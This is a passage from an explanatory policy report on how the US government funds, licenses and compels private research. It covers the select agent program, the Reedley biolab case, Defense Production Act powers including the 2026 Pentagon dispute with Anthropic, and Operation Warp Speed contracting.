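| Federal share of all US research spending | about 67% | 19% |
| Federal research money as a share of the economy | 1.86% | 0.63% |
| Share of federal research money that went to businesses | 57% | 19% |

The last row matters most for private laboratories. In 1964 more than half of the government's research money went to companies, so many industrial laboratories had to obey federal terms. Businesses now pay for about 75 percent of American research themselves. The government still funds the largest share of basic research, 40.6 percent, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. Basic research is research without an immediate use.

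Public money is a much smaller part of AI funding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's AI institute, puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI also counts about $20.4 billion of federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024. OpenAI raised nearly twice that federal total in one funding round in March 2025.

By the same figures, private investment was roughly 19 times federal spending in 2024, which is a better comparison than one year of private money with twelve years of public money. Private investment rose 160.2 percent in 2025, so it must have been about $110 billion the year before, when federal spending was about $5.9 billion.

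The two totals also measure different things. The private figure counts money that investors put into companies, which may spend it on data centers or marketing as well as research. It leaves out what companies like Google spend on AI from their own revenue. Most of the federal money is grants, nearly 80 percent of them from the National Science Foundation and the health department. Only about $0.8 billion in 2024 went through contracts and similar agreements, which companies are more likely to sign.

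### What a funding pause can still do

A funding pause can give regulators time to write rules if it starts before private investors enter the field. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, when universities still did most of that research, and the NIH had guidelines ready in 1976, the year Genentech was founded. Stem-cell research already had a corporate sponsor when the federal government limited its own funding in 2001, and the limit mostly changed who paid for the work.

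Rules for public money can also become a standard that others adopt. Cambridge did not have to write its own safety code in 1977, because the council could make the NIH's existing one compulsory. Trump's 2025 order requires agencies to make sure that the researchers they fund buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow federal screening rules. A supplier may then find it simpler to screen all its customers, including privately financed laboratories.

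A pause on federal AI grants would mostly stop university researchers, while AI laboratories carried on with investors' money. The laboratories could join the pause voluntarily, as many biotechnology firms did with the NIH guidelines. But Biogen could follow the guidelines and still build its factory, whereas an AI laboratory that stopped training new models would give up its main business while its rivals continued.

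## Does licensing work when the danger lies in private laboratories?

A company that takes no federal money can ignore the funding pauses on gain-of-function research, but it cannot legally keep Ebola virus without telling the government. Ebola virus is on a federal list of pathogens and toxins called select agents. Anyone who wants to possess one must register with a program that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. The program is permanent, though Congress gave it most of its force after an attack.

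### From shipping to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he ordered them. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* attributes the law to concern about how easily people could obtain such agents.

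The 1996 law led to rules for laboratories that shipped or received listed agents. A laboratory that already had a culture and never sent it anywhere did not have to register. In the fall of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, and five people died. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium.

Congress closed this gap in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 regulated possession for the first time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The act barred "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal records, from handling select agents, and made it a crime to hold any biological agent, listed or not, without a legitimate purpose. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required "all persons in possession of any select agent" to notify the government, according to the University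 of South Florida's *Biosafety Program*.

Because the program covers "all persons," it binds a laboratory no matter who funds its work. A start-up with private investors or a retired scientist spending his pension must register a listed bacterium, just as a university with a federal grant must, because the duty depends on possessing the bacterium. The nuclear monopoly of 1946 also relied on controlling a physical material.

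### What a private laboratory must do

Suppose a vaccine company wants to study a listed virus.

1. It applies, naming its rooms, the agents it wants, the people who will have access and the work they will do. It also writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and appoints an official who answers for compliance.
2. The FBI checks the staff against electronic records for anything that makes them restricted persons. It also checks the company itself, which it does not do for a government laboratory. Each approval lasts three years.
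3. Inspectors visit the site. If the company meets the rules, the program issues a certificate of registration.
4. The company asks permission to receive the virus, and only then can a supplier ship it.
5. Inspectors can return without warning, and the company must normally renew its registration every three years. If it wants to add a room or a new line of research, it must amend the registration.
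6. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and send in a form within seven days. A release includes an accident that exposes a worker.

In a 2010 order, President Obama added stricter rules for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, known as Tier 1. Employers must judge whether staff are suitable before giving them access to these agents. In the same order, Obama acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

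The program can suspend or revoke a registration. The 2002 law also allows fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, and a restricted person who possesses one faces up to ten.

In 2002, prosecutors used the new powers to charge Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, with keeping anthrax samples he had found while clearing out a broken freezer. He had moved them to another freezer instead of destroying them. He avoided a trial by agreeing to community service, but the case left a record that could end his hopes of a military career, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* The magazine also found that the first prosecutions had frightened prominent biologists. The law clearly reached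 people in ordinary laboratories, though Foral was a careless student, not the kind of person Congress had been worried about.

### Who registers

The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report covers 2024. At the end of that year, 230 organizations held registrations:

| Type of organization | Registered | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 82 | 3,517 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 |
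| Companies | 39 | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 |
| Private non-profits | 12 | 752 |

Companies and private non-profits therefore made up 22 percent of the total, and some of the universities were private too. The last column counts some people more than once because they work at several places. In all, 8,902 different people had access.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. The FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, and none of the four who appealed succeeded. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one organization for possible fines over its inventory and records. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping.

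The program can take years to approve a new applicant. Of the seven applications it approved in 2024, one dated from 2019 and another from 2022. The program also depends on its funding. In 2024 it sent all 197 of its final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days. In 2025, when funding for both departments lapsed in the fall, it sent 88 percent of 164 reports on time, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary for that year.

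### What the rules cost research

Scientists feared that the laws would drive people out of the field. *Pathogen Security*, a review article, cites the argument that the rules could delay work on treatments and vaccines and so leave the country more exposed to an attack. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked at the laws' effect on research by counting papers, authors, new authors and collaborations between organizations in work on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not on the list, as a comparison.

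After 2002 the field had more papers, authors and newcomers, and more organizations worked together. Research did not concentrate in a few large institutions, though some had expected it to. Dias and colleagues found that Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign scientists, but fewer joint papers on anthrax research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. The drop is odd, because the rules on possession should have mattered least for that research. One possible reason is that laboratories became wary of the whole subject.

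The study also found that authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the comparison bacterium, and that research produced fewer papers for the money. Before 2002, each million dollars of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers, and afterwards it produced 3, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. For Ebola the figure fell from 14 to 6, according to Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Moseman, in *Study*, reports that the figure for the comparison bacterium stayed the same, and blames record-keeping for much of the fall in the other two.

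The laws probably caused only part of this fall. They came at the same time as what Miller, in *Bioterrorism Research*, called "unprecedented billions of dollars" for research on bioterrorism. A field that published 170 papers on $10 million and then 340 papers on $113 million would show the same fall, from 17 papers per million to 3, even though its output had doubled. New money also takes years to produce papers, and some of it may have paid for secure buildings. The comparison bacterium can't separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the money, because research on it presumably had no similar increase in funding. The study covers only two agents, and it cannot count projects that nobody started.

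So the evidence that the rules drove away many scientists is weak. The rules more likely made each project slower and more expensive, but the study cannot separate the size of that effect from the effect of the spending boom.

### Did laboratories become safer?

The program reports that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and that it knows of no illness or death among the general public. This is encouraging, but the program is judging its own work. Deaths were probably rare before the rules too, though there is no good baseline because laboratories then had no general duty to report accidents.

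The claim also leaves out workers who fell ill and recovered. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University, which was registered, caught an infection from a listed bacterium. The university was required to report it but did not do so until April 2007, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. That summer the CDC stopped all the university's select agent work, which it could not have done to a laboratory subject only to guidelines. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

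The 2024 accident reports offer some indirect evidence that registered laboratories are safer. Laboratories reported 273 releases, none of which led to an illness. In most of them somebody may have been exposed, and the laboratories gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment. Only 69 of these people worked at registered organizations, while the other 876 were at places such as hospital laboratories, where staff often open a patient's sample before anybody knows what is in it. Because the work is different, the gap does not measure the effect of registration, but it suggests that most accidental exposure now happens outside the laboratories that the program inspects.

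Security is harder to judge. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of scientists later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had permission to use the bacterium, and he kept working with it for years after the 2002 law. A check of criminal records would not have stopped him. The Tier 1 suitability rules are meant to deal with people like him, but there have been too few attacks to show whether they work.

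### What a list leaves out

The program controls named agents, so it does not cover a new danger until officials add it to the list. SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, but the government did not list the virus that causes it until October 2012. Laboratories that held the virus then had about two months to notify the CDC, and those new to the program had about six months to meet all the rules, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012).

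Removing an agent from the list can be slow too. The law requires a review every two years, but after the Agriculture Department asked the public in March 2020 about dropping several agents, it did not make a formal proposal until January 2024. Changes to the list took effect on January 16, 2025. Since 2018 the department has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hurt research more than it reduced risk.

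Because the program regulates a list of agents, it controls few research methods and no ideas. Three kinds of experiment need approval in advance, and in 2024 the program received two requests and approved both. It cannot stop scientists from publishing what they learned. It covers some synthetic genetic material, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article, points out that this includes only whole genomes.

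The larger weakness is that the program depends on people to come forward. Even honest laboratories sometimes don't know what they have. Since 2003 the program has received at least 100 reports from organizations that found a select agent they weren't registered to hold, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). Many of these agents were in old samples whose owners had left, and some were labeled with names that scientists no longer use.

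### Reedley

In late 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a bad smell and a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found workers packing pregnancy tests, about 1,000 laboratory mice, and vials and refrigerators with labels such as "HIV", "Malaria" and "Ebola". The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents, according to a county court filing described in the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026), but nobody ever tested the vials.

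Without tests, nobody can say whether the laboratory broke the select agent rules. Ebola virus is on the select agent list, but a label on a refrigerator does not prove that the virus was inside. HIV, malaria, dengue, hepatitis and rubella are not on the list, so a private laboratory can keep them without registering with the select agent program. The PATRIOT Act's ban on holding germs without a legitimate purpose could apply to them, but prosecutors would have to prove what the owner intended.

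They charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with fraud instead. In May 2026 a jury convicted him on 12 counts, most of them for selling Chinese-made Covid tests as American ones, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. He faces up to 31 years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with running an illegal laboratory, and his lawyer denies that he ran one. The court set a hearing on his request for a new trial for November 16, 2026, and his sentencing for December 14, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

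A House committee that investigated the case found more than $1 million in payments to Zhu from banks in China and concluded that unlicensed and unknown laboratories were a serious threat. Members of Congress have called for tighter rules. *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (Los Angeles Times, May 2026) still reported a lack of laws on small independent laboratories.

In early 2026 investigators searched a house in Las Vegas and found another laboratory. KTNV traced the house to a company registered under one of Zhu's aliases. Someone who had worked there had tipped off the investigators, so the program did not help find this laboratory either.

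A law requiring every laboratory to register, whatever germs it held, would have made Zhu easier to prosecute, but it might not have helped investigators find him any sooner. After a customer sued him, he moved his business from Fresno to Reedley under a new name, and when federal investigators met him in 2023 he claimed to be somebody else.

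## What can the Defense Production Act demand of a research firm?

The select agent program could not bind the Reedley laboratory over germs that were not on the program's list, but the Defense Production Act has no such list. The president can use it on any company he thinks can supply something that national defense needs, and he doesn't have to declare an emergency first. Congress wrote the Act to get goods out of factories, though, and it fits research firms awkwardly.

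### A wartime law with a wide purpose

The Act Congress passed in September 1950 also let the president requisition property and control wages, prices and credit. Truman did not use its seizure procedure in the 1952 steel dispute because, his lawyers said, it was too cumbersome. Congress let the titles on requisition, wages and prices, labor disputes and credit lapse in 1953.

Three titles of the Act remain. Title I covers rated orders, compelled contracts and allocation. Title III covers financial incentives, and Title VII covers definitions, voluntary agreements and demands for information.

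| Power | Can a firm say no? | Use since the Korean War |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders | Only on limited grounds | Constant |
| Compelled contracts | Only on limited grounds | Rare |
| Allocation | Generally not | Hardly any before Covid-19 |
| Financial incentives | Yes | Growing since 2020 |
| Voluntary agreements | Yes | Occasional |
| Demands for information | No | Regular, mostly surveys of industries |

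Title I orders must promote "national defense", which the Act defines broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the term covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, some foreign aid and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used this growing definition to subsidize industries they favor.

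An AI model that the Army uses to plan supply routes clearly falls within the definition, but one that writes advertisements probably doesn't, even if the company trains both on the same chips.

### How a rated order works

The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. Most suppliers treat them as routine, and the Commerce Department's rules set out the procedure:

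1. An agency puts a rating and a delivery date on a contract. The highest rating, DX, is for a few top programs, and DO is for everything else.
2. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or 10 for a DX order.
3. If it accepts, it must fill the order ahead of unrated work when it can't do both on time.
4. It passes the rating to its own suppliers, who must also move the work forward.

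The supplier may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. If obeying the order delays another customer's delivery and that customer sues, the Act protects the supplier from damages.

Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a supplier may reject a rated order on grounds that include these:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the firm doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
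- The firm makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any in the past two years.

A firm must also reject a delivery date it can't meet and say when it could deliver. Someone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term could worry its executives.

Suppose a company rents its wind tunnel to carmakers and uses the spare hours to develop a quiet propeller of its own. If the Air Force places a rated order for twenty days in the tunnel next month, the company must provide them, even though a carmaker will have to wait. If the Air Force then orders the propeller design, the company can refuse because it has never sold the design to anyone. It can also refuse an order to invent a quieter submarine hull, because it doesn't do research for customers. Only the Commerce Department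 could override these refusals, and a court might then have to decide whether the Act allows it.

A firm that sells research as a service is much more exposed to rated orders than one that does research only for itself. An AI laboratory usually does both, because it sells access to some models and keeps others for its own engineers. The government could probably get priority access to the models the laboratory sells, but the laboratory would have a good argument for refusing access to those it keeps for its engineers.

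### Compelled contracts and allocation

The Act also lets the president require a capable firm to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) draws on James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that officials had barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War.

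In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the Defense Production Act to make gas companies keep supplying a California utility, though the companies feared it could not pay. In March 2020, Trump told his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company had never sold. That is the closest thing to a precedent for ordering a company to make a product new to it, but it is a weak one because General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a company that made them. General Motors signed a contract for 30,000 ventilators and never challenged the order in court.

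The Federal Emergency Management Agency used allocation in April 2020 to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its permission. The Trump and Biden administrations gave priority to vaccine contracts during the pandemic.

The president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions on all uses of Title I, but the Act requires them only for market control, not for ordinary rated orders.

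### Money, agreements and questions

Title III lets the government fund firms rather than compel them. The government can lend to private businesses, including nonprofit research corporations, and the loans can pay for "the development of technological processes". It can also guarantee loans, promise to buy a product, or subsidize it. Direct purchases and subsidies normally require the president to find that an item is essential and that American industry can't supply enough of it in time without help.

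The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since fiscal 2020. In 2025 the Defense Department used Title III to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. The Act doesn't explicitly mention buying shares.

A voluntary agreement lets competitors work together and gives companies that follow it a defense against antitrust suits. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defense. Before the companies can act, the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. The penicillin makers needed similar protection in the 1940s. Medical suppliers signed an agreement of this kind in 2020 to share information about scarce equipment.

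Section 705 lets the president demand information from "any person". He can require reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony, as long as he needs them to enforce or administer the Act. The rules require officials to define the scope of an inquiry and to check that no other agency already has the data. Anyone who willfully refuses faces up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

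If the firm asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish what it tells them unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a firm that refuses to answer. The Commerce Department has long used section 705 for mandatory surveys of industries such as shipbuilding.

### The 2023 order to report large training runs

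On October 30, 2023, President Biden used section 705 to require AI companies to report to the government. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 applied to companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very capable general models. They had to report their training plans and security, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of those clusters.

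The order set these thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own:

- **Models:** more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.
- **Clusters:** machines in one data center, joined by networks faster than 100 gigabits a second, that could in theory do 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

The thresholds for models and clusters fit together:

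10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Training never reaches a cluster's theoretical speed. At a third of that speed, the smallest reportable cluster would take about five weeks to train the smallest reportable general model.

The Commerce Department tested the questions in a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. A company would have had to report every quarter if it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months, and then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models and raised the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. Officials estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

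The order was weak because it required only reports. A company could tell the government that its model had failed a safety test and keep training it. The thresholds also measured computing power, so they would not have covered a laboratory that used a better algorithm to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations.

Critics could also challenge the legal basis of the reporting requirement, arguing that the reports had nothing to do with administering the Act because the government was not placing a rated order or paying for production. The best answer was that officials cannot decide when to use those powers without knowing what the industry can make. The shipbuilding surveys rest on the same reasoning. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Section 705 remained in the law, so a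 later president could issue a similar order without asking Congress.

### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

Trump's administration then threatened to use a much stronger part of the Act. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. Its terms barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed to that term by Friday of that week.

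Rozenshtein, writing the next day, distinguished two demands Hegseth might make. He gives the arguments he expected the two sides to make, as neither had gone to court over the Act.

The first possible demand was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, since Claude's weights and abilities would stay the same. If Anthropic pointed to its usual terms of sale, the government could turn to the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the rules let a firm refuse to supply an item it doesn't offer. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government. He cited another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side was sure to win.

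The second possible demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions. Anthropic's position looked stronger here, because a retrained model is much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. But Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make firms supply things they don't ordinarily sell. Courts have also become wary of claims to sweeping power under vague statutes, as in the Supreme Court's tariff ruling that February. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone, partly because Congress had not given the government that power. Anthropic could also have claimed that training is expression, so forced retraining would violate the First Amendment.

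Hegseth had also called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that national defense depended on its model. But Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat made the company give in.

Anthropic didn't give in, and the Pentagon then tried to get rid of the model instead of compelling the company to supply it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Trump and Hegseth announced on February 27 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and on March 3 Hegseth issued a formal finding under a 2018 procurement security law. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

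Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite answers:

- On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation under a different statute. That law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that openly enforcing a contract didn't qualify.
- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive.

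Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a weak source that appears to repost an ABC News story. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The exclusion and the California ruling both stood.

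The appeals court's reasoning could help Anthropic if the government ever tried to force it to retrain Claude, though the court did not interpret the Defense Production Act. If trained restrictions are part of Claude's design, a Claude without them looks like a different product. The ruling helps less with contract terms, which Anthropic can revise without changing the model.

### Could the Act make a laboratory stop?

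The Act's text gives the government some basis for restricting what a firm does. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation directive can require a firm to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it from using particular materials, services or facilities. The 2020 mask order stopped companies from doing something they wanted to do.

But that order was meant to keep masks in the country for people who needed them. The rules allow allocation only when supply is too short for rated orders to meet defense needs, or when rated orders would severely disrupt the economy. Officials who want to stop a training run because the model might be dangerous are not facing a shortage of that model or trying to get more of it.

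A government could try to get around this by claiming a shortage of computing power. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company for a three-month training run. The Defense Department places a rated order with the cloud company for 60,000 of them, for its own work. If the run slows in proportion, the laboratory now needs

3 months × 100,000 ÷ 40,000 = 7.5 months

This would delay the run without stopping it, and the government would have to pay for the 60,000 chips. It would also need a real defense use for them, since a judge might conclude that an order for chips that then sat idle was a pretext.

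A direct order to stop training would probably fare worse. The Act's purpose is to expand and direct supply, the rules require a shortage, and courts now expect Congress to grant powers this large in clear words. A judge would be more likely to accept an order that moved chips from one customer to another than one whose only purpose was to leave them unused. Defenders of the order could argue that preventing a catastrophe promotes national defense, and that the allocation power lets the president set any conditions he thinks appropriate.

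If the laboratories wanted to slow down together, a voluntary agreement would avoid much of this difficulty. The government could use it to protect them from antitrust claims while they paused. The agreement would not bind a laboratory that declined to join, and the Attorney General would still have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work.

### When the powers expire

Congress has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. Titles I and III and most of Title VII, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them. The provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from lawsuits don't expire.

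The powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the first lapse, which covered the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to give military orders priority, so an expiry doesn't leave the armed forces without any priority. A lapse would be more serious for a government trying to question or direct AI laboratories, because those other laws mainly concern military supplies.

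The powers were due to lapse again on September 30, 2026. The stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved that date to December 11. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 on August 8 and the House by 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day, so the powers did not lapse.

Trump could therefore still use Title III for the oil industry on October 22. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that his memo declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defense and allowed financial incentives. The memo did not order any company to act. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that he also waived the usual statutory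 requirements.

Congress will decide what happens after December 11. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House budget office had asked for another stopgap law, to run until March 31, 2027. To keep the Act in force, that law would also have to extend the Act's own expiry date. Congress could also extend the Act through the annual defense bill, as it did in 2018. By late October the House had passed this year's version but the Senate's had stalled, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

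A longer renewal is in H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which House members introduced on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. It would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and make several changes:

- The president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
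- The maximum fines for refusing to provide information, and for leaking it, would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The government could not use the Act to buy shares if that left it with 15 percent or more of a company.
- A new subcommittee would study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense.

The first change would turn rated orders, compelled contracts and allocation from standing powers into emergency powers, so an order like the one Hegseth threatened would have needed a declared emergency. This might not restrain a president much, because he can declare an emergency himself, and officials might stretch the emergency over cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015 to cover AI. The bill would not apply the same condition to section 705, so a president could still demand reports from AI laboratories without an emergency.

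## Did Operation Warp Speed direct private research or pay for it?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies, but they relied mainly on money. On May 15, 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments to speed up Covid vaccines. Companies could refuse its offers, and Pfizer declined some of the support available to it.

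Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, became the program's chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics officer, ran its operations. Slaoui left the board of Moderna, a biotechnology company, to take the job. The program backed both Moderna and GSK, so, as in the Second World War, people choosing the contractors knew some of them well.

The program aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. By mid-March 2021 the two departments had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six vaccine companies, according to *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

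### Six candidates of three types

Nobody knew in May 2020 which vaccine would work. Officials looked for candidates with good early data that could enter large trials between July and November, and whose makers could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They backed six, two of each type:

- **mRNA** (Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech): the injection carries genetic instructions, and the body's cells follow them to make a protein from the virus's surface. The immune system learns to attack it.
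- **Viral vector** (AstraZeneca, and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen): an altered cold virus that cannot reproduce delivers the instructions.
- **Protein** (Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK): the injection contains the protein itself.

American regulators had never licensed a vaccine of the first two types. If one type proved unsafe or impossible to make in bulk, the others might still succeed.

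### Making doses before the results came in

A vaccine company normally tests a product on a few people, then on more, then on thousands, and stops to study the results before each new stage because each costs more than the last and most candidates fail. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the six companies shortened this process. Every company that had begun its final, largest trial by January 2021 started it before finishing its first trial. One company reviewed its middle-stage results in three weeks instead of the usual six months. At least half started testing people before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from earlier vaccines of the same type or running the animal studies at the same time. All six still collected safety data from a small number of people before moving on to thousands.

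The companies also began large-scale production during the trials, which is called manufacture at risk. Suppose a final trial takes six months and making the first 50 million doses takes four. A company that waits for the results has doses after ten months, and one that starts early has them after six. But if the vaccine fails, the company that started early has to throw its doses away. If they cost $600 million and the vaccine has an even chance of failing, the company expects to lose $300 million to save four months. Few companies would accept that bet, because most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine goes to other people. A government might accept it, and the US government paid for much of the early production.

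The NIH encouraged companies to use standard trial designs. The large trials the government helped fund shared a safety board and used similar measures of success, which made their results easier to compare. Pfizer ran its trial separately.

### Contracts outside the usual rules

Most of the companies signed "other transaction agreements," which Congress allows certain agencies to make without following the ordinary federal purchasing rules. The two sides can therefore negotiate almost every term, including who gets the inventions and when the government pays. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) traces the idea to the 1958 law that created NASA.

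GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) counted $8.9 billion in such agreements for vaccines by March 2021. Officials took a median of 54 days to sign the six agreements they made after asking for Covid proposals, compared with nearly ten months for eleven earlier Defense Department agreements. Part of the speed came from starting work before settling the terms. The Army's awards to Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca left terms such as total cost unsettled until December 2020, much as OSRD contractors had begun work under letters of intent.

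The Defense Department's authority covered prototypes, so the department treated the first 100 million doses from each of five companies as a prototype project. When officials wanted more doses from Pfizer in December 2020, the company had not yet delivered all 100 million, so its prototype project was incomplete. The department therefore bought the next 200 million under ordinary contracts.

Outsiders found these deals hard to follow. An emergency spending law let the department tell Congress about the largest agreements after signing them, rather than 30 days before. The federal contracts database listed $7.2 billion as going to one management firm, which passed nearly all of it to five drug companies.

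The government also shielded the companies from most lawsuits, using a 2005 law that lets the health secretary protect makers of emergency medical products. He applied it to Covid products in March 2020. Injured people could apply to a federal compensation fund but could sue only for willful misconduct.

When the program used compulsion, it mostly compelled suppliers. By December 2020 officials had placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. Materials were scarce, and one vaccine factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. The ratings determined who got the chemicals and equipment, while the vaccine companies' scientists kept working on their own designs.

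### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna and Pfizer made the same type of vaccine and finished a week apart, but according to GAO they had very different deals with the government.

| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| First federal development money | $430 million, April 2020 | None |
| First order | August 2020: 100 million doses at $12.25 | July 2020: 100 million doses at $19.50 |
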